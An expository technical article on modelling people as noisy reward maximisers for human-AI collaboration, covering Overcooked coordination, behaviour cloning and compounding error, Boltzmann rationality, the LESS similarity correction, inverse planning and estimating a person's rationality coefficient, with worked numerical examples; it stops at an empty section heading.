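# Modelling People as Approximate Reward Maximisers in Human-AI Collaboration

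## Three ways to deal with the person a machine works with

Human-AI collaboration is the study of machines that share a task with a person, such as a car merging among human drivers or a program playing one of two characters in a cooperative game. The outcome depends on both parties, so the machine needs a way to deal with what the person will do next. One approach assumes that the person is pursuing a goal imperfectly, and computes their likely actions from that goal. Roboticists call this a theory-of-mind model, a term from psychology. The main alternative fits a statistical model to recordings of people without modelling their goals.

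### Two cooks in a small kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped grid of tiles. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup served earns the team 20 points.

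The *state* is everything in the kitchen that affects what happens next: where each cook stands, what each is holding, and how full the pots are. At every time step, each cook takes one of six *actions* (four directions of movement, waiting, or "interact", which might mean picking up an onion or putting it down). A *transition function* gives the next state from the current state and both cooks' actions. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the game.

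Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when one pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. The person is standing near the dishes and the finished soup, while the machine faces the unfilled pot. The layout makes it easier for the person to bring onions and the machine to deliver soup, so the best joint plan is for the person to turn round and get an onion while the machine fetches a dish. But the person seems about to pick up a dish. If the machine assumes the person will follow the best joint plan, it also goes for a dish, and nobody fills the pot. The machine would do better to predict the person's actual move and fill the pot itself.

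The machine chooses its policy π_R to maximise the expected total reward E[Σ R | π_R, π_H], where π_H is the person's policy. The π_R that does this for a given π_H is the machine's *best response*. The machine cannot control π_H or look it up.

Wrongly assuming that the other player is perfect matters less in a competitive game. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which a machine plans for a perfect opponent and chooses a branch worth 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the machine chooses a branch worth 8, but its partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst possible result. They use this difference to explain why self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself, has worked so well in games like Go but transfers poorly to a shared kitchen.

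The person may also want something other than the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. An agent trained only with partners who cooked for points ignored this preference and spoiled the cook's soups by mixing in onions.

### What to assume about the person

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods for human-robot interaction (HRI) by how much structure they assume in the human's behaviour.

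Model-free learning is at one end of the range. The machine learns how to act without modelling the person, whom it treats as part of the environment. It tries actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more reward. This requires no assumption about how people decide, but it takes a lot of data. The machine has to gather that data with a person or a simulated stand-in, much of it while it still performs badly. In Swamy and colleagues' driving simulations, model-free learning took several orders of magnitude more data than the alternatives and still did worse.

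An imitation-based model, which Swamy and colleagues call a black box, predicts the person's actions directly. It relies on those actions depending in some regular way on the situation, and training on recordings of people recovers that dependence. Swamy and colleagues use a neural network with three layers of 128 units, which predicts the person's plan from both parties' recent histories, the current state and the machine's planned actions. For their training data, Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 games between human pairs for each kitchen layout, some 18,000 time steps. Ideally, the training recordings also cover the situations that the machine's own behaviour will bring about, which is harder to achieve.

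A theory-of-mind model adds the assumption that the person is optimising a reward function whose general form the designer knows. Swamy and colleagues write it as

r_H = θ · φ(x_H, x_R, u_H, u_R)

where x and u are the states and actions of human and robot, φ is a list of features and θ a list of weights. For a driver the features include closeness to other cars, distance from the lane edges and forward progress. Only the weights need learning. Inverse reinforcement learning finds them by searching for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. To predict the person, the machine then works out which actions would earn the most under those weights. (Many versions spread probability over the better options instead of betting on the single best one.) The recordings can be of people interacting with other people, and fewer of them will do if the assumptions hold.

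In the kitchen, the features might be onion soups, tomato soups and distance walked. A cook who avoids onions would then differ from other cooks in one or two weights, and we could use the same weights to predict what this person would do in a kitchen they have never played in. But this approach can require strong assumptions. Swamy and colleagues assume that the driver they model can see the robot's future plan, which they acknowledge amounts to mind-reading.

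Once they have predicted the person's response, the imitation-based and theory-of-mind methods both search for the plan that gives the machine the highest reward, so comparing them can isolate what the assumption about goals contributes. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, January 2019 version) interprets this contribution as a trade-off between bias and variance. The assumed structure, even if somewhat wrong, keeps a model from fitting accidents of the sample when there are few recordings, but a wrong structure also keeps it from fitting the person when there are many.

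### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest imitation method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model by supervised learning. Each recorded time step is a training example, with the state as the input and the person's action as the correct output. Carroll and colleagues' cloned cook assigns a probability to each of the six actions, and the training loss (cross-entropy, or log loss) penalises it for giving a low probability to the action the person took.

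Supervised learning can be expected to give accurate results only on cases that resemble the training examples. A cloned policy stops meeting that condition as soon as it runs, because its own actions determine which states come next. One wrong action leads to a state that is rare in the recordings, where the policy is more likely to choose wrongly again. The difference between the situations in training and those in use is called *distribution shift*, and the resulting growth of error over a run is called *compounding error*. The kitchen clones may have shown a crude form of compounding error. They sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made them take a random action to get free.

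Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal argument for how fast the error can grow. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step, and that after its first error it is lost, at a cost of 1 for every step from then on. In a run of T steps, the first error falls at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and costs T−t+1. The expected cost is therefore

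Σ ε(1−ε)^(t−1) (T−t+1) ≤ ε(T + (T−1) + … + 1) = εT(T+1)/2

which is of order εT². With ε = 0.001, the expected cost is about 19 steps in a run of 200 and about 70 in a run of 400: twice the length, nearly four times the damage. If errors had no effect on later states, the longer run would contain 0.4 of an error on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound that the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and some problems do produce quadratic growth. Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, runs the learned policy, collects the actions the expert would have taken in the states it reached, adds them to the training data and repeats. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert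 takes over afterwards. Where an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear. Using DAgger to model a human partner means repeatedly going back to the person for more data.

The quadratic figure is a worst case, and later work has clarified when it applies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that cloning with log loss can achieve linear growth if the expert is deterministic, the policy shares its parameters across time steps, and the family of policies under consideration contains the expert's. People are not deterministic, and for randomly varying experts they find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The requirement that the family contain the expert's policy seems even less likely to hold for people. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning error depended strongly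 on run length in its experiments, and suggests that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of samples. If a cloned model leaves out something the person is attending to, more recordings of the same kind will not correct the omission.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, make things worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator suffers an error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's own states, even though the physical system damps out disturbances. Their result also covers inverse reinforcement learning that has no further contact with the environment, so inferring a reward does not by itself avoid the problem. The result assumes that the learner does not know how actions change the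 state, whereas Swamy and colleagues' planner knows this from the start. Imitation learning also has partial remedies. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the problem, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states reduces it.

A machine that works with a person and constantly replans can observe what the person actually does at each step, so its prediction errors compound only over the period it plans for. But the machine's plan also changes the situation the person responds to. For example, recordings of people driving next to a car at constant speed contain little information about how they respond when a car merges in front of them, so a model trained to imitate those recordings has to extrapolate. A theory-of-mind model instead recomputes what the driver would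 prefer in the new situation, which is a principled way to predict the response, although the prediction may still be wrong.

### Where the assumption of goals comes from

The idea of predicting people from their goals draws heavily on research on infants. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took a straight path they had never seen, which suggests that they expected the shorter route. Gergely and Csibra, in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), propose that one-year-olds relate actions, goals and physical constraints through a single principle, that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. They call this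 interpretation non-mentalistic because the infant need not attribute thoughts to the circle. Liu and Spelke (2016) treat the origins of the ability as an open question but note that children attribute beliefs and desires by the age of five.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Their model agent moves through a maze, pays a small cost per step until it reaches its goal, and usually but not always picks the cheaper action. Bayes' rule runs this backwards:

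P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

A goal gains probability if it would have made the observed actions likely. This is *inverse planning*.

In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of an "alien" moving through a maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 stimuli, the average ratings correlated at r = 0.97 with a model in which the alien occasionally changes its goal, and at 0.82 with a model in which its goal is fixed. However, they also correlated at 0.96 with a crude rule based only on the alien's latest move.

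The evidence for inverse planning over the last-move rule therefore comes from a small set of trials in which their predictions differ. In one, the alien went around the wall although the gap offered a shortcut to goal B, and then made a move that fitted A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as expected if they remembered that the alien had not used the gap. The last-move rule gave the two goals almost equal probabilities.

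Even taken at face value, this evidence concerns how observers interpret an agent whom the experimenters have introduced as goal-directed. It does not show whether real people behave like the agent in the model, since observers can share a convenient but false assumption. Swamy and colleagues add that even if people use such a model on each other, it is "not at all clear" that robots should. A robot may have far more recordings to learn from than a person meeting a stranger, and so may need a shortcut less.

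### Two senses of "theory of mind"

In developmental psychology, the phrase "theory of mind" is closely tied to false-belief tests. A child watches a puppet put a marble in a basket and leave. Another puppet moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks the child where the first puppet will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must keep the puppet's belief separate from the facts. Theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models often present similar written stories and score the answers.

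The robotics term refers to a component that predicts actions from a reward function, and it need not represent beliefs. Baker and colleagues' maze model assumes that the agent sees everything, so its beliefs always match the environment. They sketch a fuller version with separate beliefs but do not implement it. Given the marble story, the maze model would predict that the puppet goes straight to the box. A system that scores well on written belief questions may still be unable to predict which way a cook will turn.

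The meaning of "computational theory of mind" varies even within research on human-AI teams. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) use the term for a model that simulates how a person learns from remembered outcomes, rather than for inverse planning. They object that many existing methods treat the human policy as fixed, although people change their strategy as they gain experience. In a task with two options per trial, their model matched at most 65% of participants' choices with default settings, and 80% after they fitted it to each participant, but they measured the 80% on the same choices they used for fitting.

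## From a reward function to predicted actions

A theory-of-mind model uses a reward function to assign a probability to each thing the person might do next. A planner calculates the total reward each option would lead to, and a choice rule turns those totals into probabilities.

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, built a model of this kind for drivers, using much the same weighted features as Swamy and colleagues. A planner takes the last 10 time steps of everyone's motion and searches for a driver's best trajectory over the next 30. That trajectory depends on where the other cars will be, so the planner predicts the more distant cars first and works inwards. Sun and colleagues point out that such a model can predict braking before any brake light comes on, because slowing down is the best way to make progress without a collision,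 whereas an imitation-based model might only learn that braking goes with brake lights.

### The perfect optimiser

Planning has to look beyond immediate reward. Picking up an onion earns a cook nothing in itself, but it leads to soup. The planner therefore gives each action *a* in state *s* a value Q(s, a), which counts the reward now and the reward that becomes available afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

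V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight (γ = 1 means no discounting). If the task has a final time step, the planner starts there, where Q equals r, and works backwards.

A perfect optimiser always takes the action with the highest Q. Suppose a commuter can choose between routes of 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and the reward is minus the number of minutes. The model predicts the 10-minute route with certainty, so if the commuter takes the 11-minute route even once, the model has assigned probability zero to something that happened. This also breaks inverse planning, because one suboptimal action permanently rules out the person's true goal.

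### Boltzmann rationality

The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes better options more likely without making worse ones impossible. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write it for a whole trajectory τ as

p(τ) ∝ exp(β × return of τ)

where the return is the total (discounted) reward along the trajectory. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to these weights, so dividing each weight by their sum gives the probability. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*.

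At β = 1, the three routes have weights e^(−10), e^(−11) and e^(−12), a ratio of 1 : 0.37 : 0.14. Dividing each term of the ratio by the sum, 1.50, gives the middle column below.

| Route | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 11 minutes | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 12 minutes | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

At β = 0 the commuter picks at random, and as β grows the commuter's predicted choices approach those of a perfect optimiser. Each extra minute divides a route's probability by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3.

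The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so routes of 40, 41 and 42 minutes would get the same probabilities as the routes in the table, although a real commuter might care less about an extra minute on a 40-minute trip than on a 10-minute one. The meaning of β also depends on the units of reward. If the reward were minus the number of seconds, β would have to be 1/60 to give the middle column, and β = 1 would describe someone who almost never errs. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that earlier work often left β out, which sets it to 1, or fixed it by a rule of thumb, even though it can be estimated from a person's choices.

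### Choosing one action at a time

Listing every trajectory soon becomes impossible. A cook with six actions per step has about 60 million possible sequences over just ten steps. Boltzmann rationality therefore also has a form for single actions, which replaces the planner's maximum with a softened one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

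*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives this recursion, known as soft value iteration, with β absorbed into the reward weights. The planner again works backwards from the last step. As β grows, V approaches the ordinary maximum.

To see how the two forms relate, suppose the commuter chooses in stages. A left turn at the first junction leads to the 10-minute route. A right turn leads to a second junction, where the 11- and 12-minute routes split. With β = 1, no discounting and all the travel time counted at the end, the second junction has the value log(e^(−11) + e^(−12)) = −10.69. The probability of turning left is then e^(−10) / (e^(−10) + e^(−10.69)) = 0.67, as before. At the second junction, the commuter takes the 11-minute route with probability 0.73, so the overall probability of that route is 0.33 × 0.73 = 0.24, also as before.

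The value of the second junction, −10.69, is slightly higher than that of the best route beyond it, −11, because the soft maximum gives a place more value when it has several tolerable ways onward. If the planner used the ordinary maximum and softened only the final choice, the left turn would get a probability of 0.73, and the action-by-action prediction would no longer match the prediction over whole routes.

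Gleave and Toyer prove that the match holds in general when the starting state is fixed and the dynamics are *deterministic*, meaning each action has only one possible result. The match is exact without discounting, but with discounting it holds only for a modified likelihood that gives later actions less weight.

### When outcomes involve luck

The two forms give different predictions when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the commuter can take only the 10-minute route or a shortcut over a level crossing. The shortcut takes 5 minutes if the barrier is up and 60 if it is down, and each happens half the time. The natural way to extend the trajectory form is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events. At β = 1, the 5-minute trip has weight 0.5 × e^(−5) and the ordinary route has weight e^(−10), so the predicted probability of the 5-minute trip is 0.99. But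 the barrier is up only half the time, so no policy could produce that outcome in more than half of all trips.

Gleave and Toyer, who analyse a similar risky shortcut, explain the error as treating good luck as something the person can choose, subject to a penalty. The penalty for a favourable coin flip is log 2, or about 0.69, which is small when the flip saves five minutes. The action form instead averages over the barrier's possible states before predicting the choice. The shortcut is worth −32.5 on average, so the predicted probability of taking it is practically zero. Ghosal and colleagues treat demonstrations as sequences of action choices because a person cannot select a trajectory in advance if part of it depends on chance.

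This matters even in a kitchen where every action has a fixed effect, because one cook usually cannot be sure what the other will do, so the machine's moves are a source of chance for the person. Swamy and colleagues remove that uncertainty by assuming that the driver can see the robot's plan.

### Why an exponential?

Many rules would favour shorter routes without ruling out longer ones. Researchers have defended the exponential on three different grounds.

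**Luce's choice axiom.** The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on what else is available. If the 12-minute route closes, the other two get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, still a ratio of 2.7. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that the axiom implies each option has some positive desirability v, and that its probability is v divided by the sum of v over all the options. The axiom does not specify how v depends on reward, so v = exp(R) is a further assumption.

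Economists call the resulting formula the multinomial logit. They can also derive it by assuming that people misjudge each option's value by a random amount, and that these errors are independent and follow an extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, see no clear economic or psychological reason why the errors should have that distribution.

**Maximum entropy.** Suppose we know only that the commuter's average trip takes 10.42 minutes. Many habits would fit, such as taking the 10-minute route 58% of the time and the 11-minute route otherwise. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the facts, which here gives the 10-, 11- and 12-minute routes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For longer tasks, Gleave and Toyer require the model to match the person's average total of each feature.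 The solution has a multiplier for each feature, and these multipliers serve as the reward weights θ.

Their version maximises *causal* entropy, which measures only the randomness in the person's actions. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes randomness in the world. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra part "bonus entropy" and warns that maximising it can produce policies that seek out unpredictable places.

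Maximum entropy is a cautious choice because it minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that fit the data. That is a reason for a modeller with little information to use the formula, but it is not evidence that people decide this way. The feature-matching argument also assumes that the reward is linear in its features. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument no longer holds when the reward is a neural network, though the method still seems to work in practice.

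**Costly deliberation.** Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer an account of the person instead. They suppose that people start from a default policy *q*, which gives the probabilities with which they would act without thinking, and that moving away from it takes effort. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, set the problem out as choosing the probabilities p(a) that maximise

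Σ_a p(a) U(a) − (1/κ) Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second, called the relative entropy or KL divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as p departs from it. The parameter κ sets how cheap departures are. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, we subtract λ(Σ_a p(a) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

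U(a) − (1/κ)(log(p(a)/q(a)) + 1) − λ = 0

log(p(a)/q(a)) = κU(a) − κλ − 1

The last two terms are the same for every option, so they disappear when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves

p(a) ∝ q(a) × exp(κU(a))

The objective is strictly concave as long as q gives every option some probability, so this is its only maximum. κ has the same role as β. At κ = 0 the person follows the default, and as κ grows their choices approach those of a perfect optimiser. If the default is uniform, q cancels and the model reduces to ordinary Boltzmann rationality, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes.

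A non-uniform default can represent habit. Suppose the commuter would unthinkingly take the 12-minute route 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. At κ = 1, the predicted probabilities for the 10-, 11- and 12-minute routes become 0.41, 0.15 and 0.44, so the habitual route is still slightly more likely than the fastest one. At κ = 3, the 10-minute route's probability rises to 0.93. An option with a default probability of zero stays at zero however good it is, which might suit a road the commuter has never heard of. The default can also be a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour, which is one way to combine the two approaches.

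Zhu and colleagues apply the formula to a user who accepts or rejects edits that an AI assistant proposes. They assume that the default favours rejection more strongly for larger edits, because these take more effort to check. The model can therefore predict that a user will reject an edit that would have improved their work. They tested their assistant only on simulated users.

The derivation gives an exponential because the penalty is logarithmic. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information penalties lead to other choice rules. Ortega and Braun defend the logarithm with three axioms: the penalty for a change depends only on its probability, the penalties for successive changes add up, and less probable changes have larger penalties. These axioms are reasonable for a measure of information, but they less obviously describe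 mental effort. The penalty depends on how far the final probabilities are from the default, not on how hard the problem was. Comparing two journey times on a road sign therefore has the same penalty as working them out from a map, unless the modeller changes κ.

Ortega and Braun also note that the same formula can be interpreted as maximum entropy or as bounded rationality. A good fit between the formula and a person's choices is therefore no evidence that the person is weighing utility against effort.

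### Near-copies of an option

Under Luce's axiom, adding a near-duplicate of one option lowers the predicted probability of every existing option, a problem the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose the commuter discovers a second 11-minute route that differs from the first only in using a parallel street for one block. At β = 1 the weights are now 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, and the probability of the 10-minute route falls from 0.67 to 0.53. With ten versions of the 11-minute route in total, it would fall to 0.21, so the model would predict that the commuter usually takes a slower route, even though the added routes are nearly identical to one they already had.

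Boltzmann rationality's predictions depend partly on how many similar paths are available. Bobu and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem in robotics, because the possible paths of a car or an arm form a continuum in which nearly every path has close neighbours. For example, Boltzmann rationality favours a wide gap over a narrow one, even if a path through either is equally good, because the wide gap contains more similar paths.

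Their correction, called LESS (for "limiting errors due to similar selections"), divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, itself included:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′)

The similarity *s* is highest for trajectories with identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. The curve's width is estimated from a sample of trajectories. If the two 11-minute routes count as identical to each other and entirely unlike the others, their weights are halved and the probability of the 10-minute route returns to 0.67. If the two count as half similar, that probability is 0.62.

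The result depends on which features the comparison uses. If duration were the only feature, two 11-minute routes on opposite sides of town would count as copies of each other. Measuring similarity therefore requires features that the reward function may leave out, such as which side of an obstacle a path passes on.

Bobu and colleagues tested the correction with 80 online participants, excluding three who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short paths, one on each side of the obstacle, plus a poor path through it as the attention check. In this group, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same paths and two more equally short ones on the right. Boltzmann rationality predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. Fifteen people (41%) went left.

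That differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although a modest error in LESS could easily go undetected in a sample of 37. The participants also preferred one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted. Still, the study supports the basic complaint about duplicates in a case designed to expose the problem.

The correction also affects what a robot infers from a demonstration. Under Boltzmann rationality, a demonstration with few similar alternatives is stronger evidence about the reward than one with many, because similar alternatives take up much of the probability. In simulations, each model recovered the true reward better when the simulated person had followed that model, so the choice between them matters, but the simulations cannot show which model real people follow.

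Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. Since nobody knew the participants' true rewards, the researchers measured consistency by repeating each inference with ten different random samples of alternative trajectories. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than Boltzmann rationality when inferring from one person's demonstration with 100 or fewer alternatives. The difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, Boltzmann rationality was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its inference, which would make the result stable but not necessarily correct.

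The account in which deliberation takes effort suggests another way to handle copies. Matějka and McKay show that someone who must spend effort to learn about their options, but knows in advance that two of them are equally good, ignores the duplicate. In the formula with a default policy, splitting one route's default probability between its two versions does the same and restores the 0.67. A uniform default over four listed routes brings the problem back. A uniform default is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because it depends on how the modeller has divided up the options.

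### What past actions add

Laidlaw and Dragan point out another limitation, which correcting for similarity does not remove. They describe a commuter who takes a longer route four days in a row. If that is the 11-minute route above, the model with β = 1 gave these four choices a combined probability of about 0.4%, yet on the fifth morning it still predicts the 10-minute route with probability 0.67.

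This follows from the action form, in which the probability of a whole run is a product of terms π(a | s), each depending only on the state at that moment. To predict the next action given everything so far, we divide the probability of the run including that action by the probability of the run up to that point. All the earlier terms cancel:

p(a_t | s_1, a_1, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t)

Once the designer has fixed the reward and β, past actions don't change the model's prediction of the next action in a given state. Adding a commuter's route from yesterday to the state changes the prediction only if the reward or the effects of actions depend on that route. A model that predicts separate choices instead of whole policies treats each departure from the best route as an independent random error, however often the commuter repeats it.

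## Learning a person's goal and reliability from their actions

A person's past actions change the machine's prediction when it is unsure of their reward function or of β, because the actions are evidence about both. Before deployment, a designer can fit a reward function to a large set of recordings. During the task, the machine may see only a few steps before it has to act, so it usually compares a short list of possible goals.

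### Updating a belief during a task

Suppose a cook stands in a corridor with onions at one end and dishes at the other. Each step costs 1, and the value of a step is minus the length of the shortest path that begins with it. If the cook wants dishes, a step towards the onions adds two steps to the trip, one out and one back. The two possible steps therefore differ in value by 2, and Boltzmann rationality gives

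P(step towards onions | wants onions) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β))

P(step towards onions | wants dishes) = 1 / (1 + e^(2β))

At β = 1, the cook steps towards the onions with probability 0.88 if the onions are the goal and 0.12 if they are not. If the machine starts with a probability of 0.5 for each goal and sees one step towards the onions, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the onions are the goal to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. A second such step raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. At β = 0.2, the same two steps raise it only to 0.60 and then 0.69, because a cook who often errs might well take two steps the wrong way.

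Each step towards the onions multiplies the odds by e^(2β), and each step back divides them by the same factor. Three steps forward and one back therefore give the same odds as two steps forward.

The machine predicts the next step by averaging its probability under each goal, weighted by the machine's belief in that goal. Before the cook moves, a step towards the onions has probability 0.5. After two such steps at β = 1, another has probability 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12 ≈ 0.87.

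A step is informative about a person's goal only if some goals make it more likely than others. If the onions and dishes were both to the left, a step left would leave the belief unchanged. A person's errors can even make their actions more informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whichever reward they prefer, so the move doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which reveals it.

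Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the machine's list. If a cook is walking to a fire extinguisher beyond the onions, and the extinguisher isn't on the list, the machine assigns more and more probability to the cook wanting onions.

### Fitting reward weights beforehand

A list of goals is too coarse to capture preferences such as how a driver trades progress against distance from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning instead fits the reward weights θ. Many popular methods do this by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*).

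Let Φ(τ) be the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ. If every action has a fixed effect, and we absorb β into the weights, Boltzmann rationality gives

p(τ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_τ′ exp(θ · Φ(τ′))

The average log-likelihood of N recorded trajectories is then

L(θ) = θ · (1/N) Σ_i Φ(τ_i) − log Z(θ)

To see how to improve the weights, we differentiate. The first term gives the average totals in the recordings. The second gives

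∇ log Z(θ) = Σ_τ Φ(τ) exp(θ · Φ(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ) Φ(τ)

which is the average the model expects. So

∇L(θ) = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

If the recorded cook delivers six tomato soups per game and the model predicts an average of four, we raise the weight on tomato soups. For the commuter with routes of 10, 11 and 12 minutes, the only feature is the number of minutes. Suppose the recorded trips average 10.42 minutes. With a weight of 0, the model predicts an average of 11, so the gradient is 10.42 − 11 = −0.58 and we lower the weight. At a weight of −1, the predicted average is also 10.42, so the gradient is zero and the fitting stops. This is the same as the maximum entropy solution, where we also required the averages to match.

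The second derivative of L is minus the variance of the feature totals, so it is never positive. L therefore has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. But each step of the search takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to recompute the person's expected behaviour for the new weights.

Since β depends on the units of reward, the fit determines only the product of β and θ. That product is enough to predict more choices of the same kind. β matters separately when something else fixes the size of the rewards, as in the corridor, where each step has a reward of −1, or when one person's reliability varies between tasks.

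### Estimating how reliable a person is

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a separate calibration phase. They give the person a known reward function, ask them to act on it, and choose the β that makes their responses most likely. In their simulations, they used four calibration rewards with five responses to each, then inferred an unknown reward from five further responses. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one. The common default of β = 1 did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than β = 1 implies.

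They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The corridor shows why. Suppose the cook wants dishes but mistakenly takes one step towards the onions:

| Assumed β | Belief in the true goal after a mistaken step | Belief in the true goal after a correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Assuming a low β makes the machine slow to reach the right conclusion, but assuming a high β makes it almost certain of the wrong one after the person makes a single mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that if a choice earns less than the best option by an amount d, its likelihood under the true reward is at most e^(−βd), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person chose perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the machine assumes.

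They advise guessing low when unsure of a person's reliability (β), but a low guess can also make the machine choose worse questions. In one simulation, the person was very reliable when comparing two trajectories (β = 10) and very unreliable when demonstrating one (β = 0.1). A machine that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons, which affected the questions it asked. Even when β was the same for both, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β.

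In a study with seven people, the researchers gave participants slippery controls to make the demonstrations hard. Using a fitted β instead of the default improved inferences from the demonstrations, but made little difference for the comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. With so few participants, these results are only suggestive. Calibration also requires people to act on a reward function they are given, which is easier in a grid game than in a kitchen.

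β can also vary from one response to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. A second language model estimates the probability D that a known cognitive bias influenced a choice, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. Choices that look biased then have less influence on the fitted reward. Horter and colleagues report that the resulting models preferred biased answers less often. However, they constructed the biased preferences from test questions with known better answers, and they tuned k and t on similar questions. A person's choice between two soups has no answer key.

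### When the person stops fitting the model

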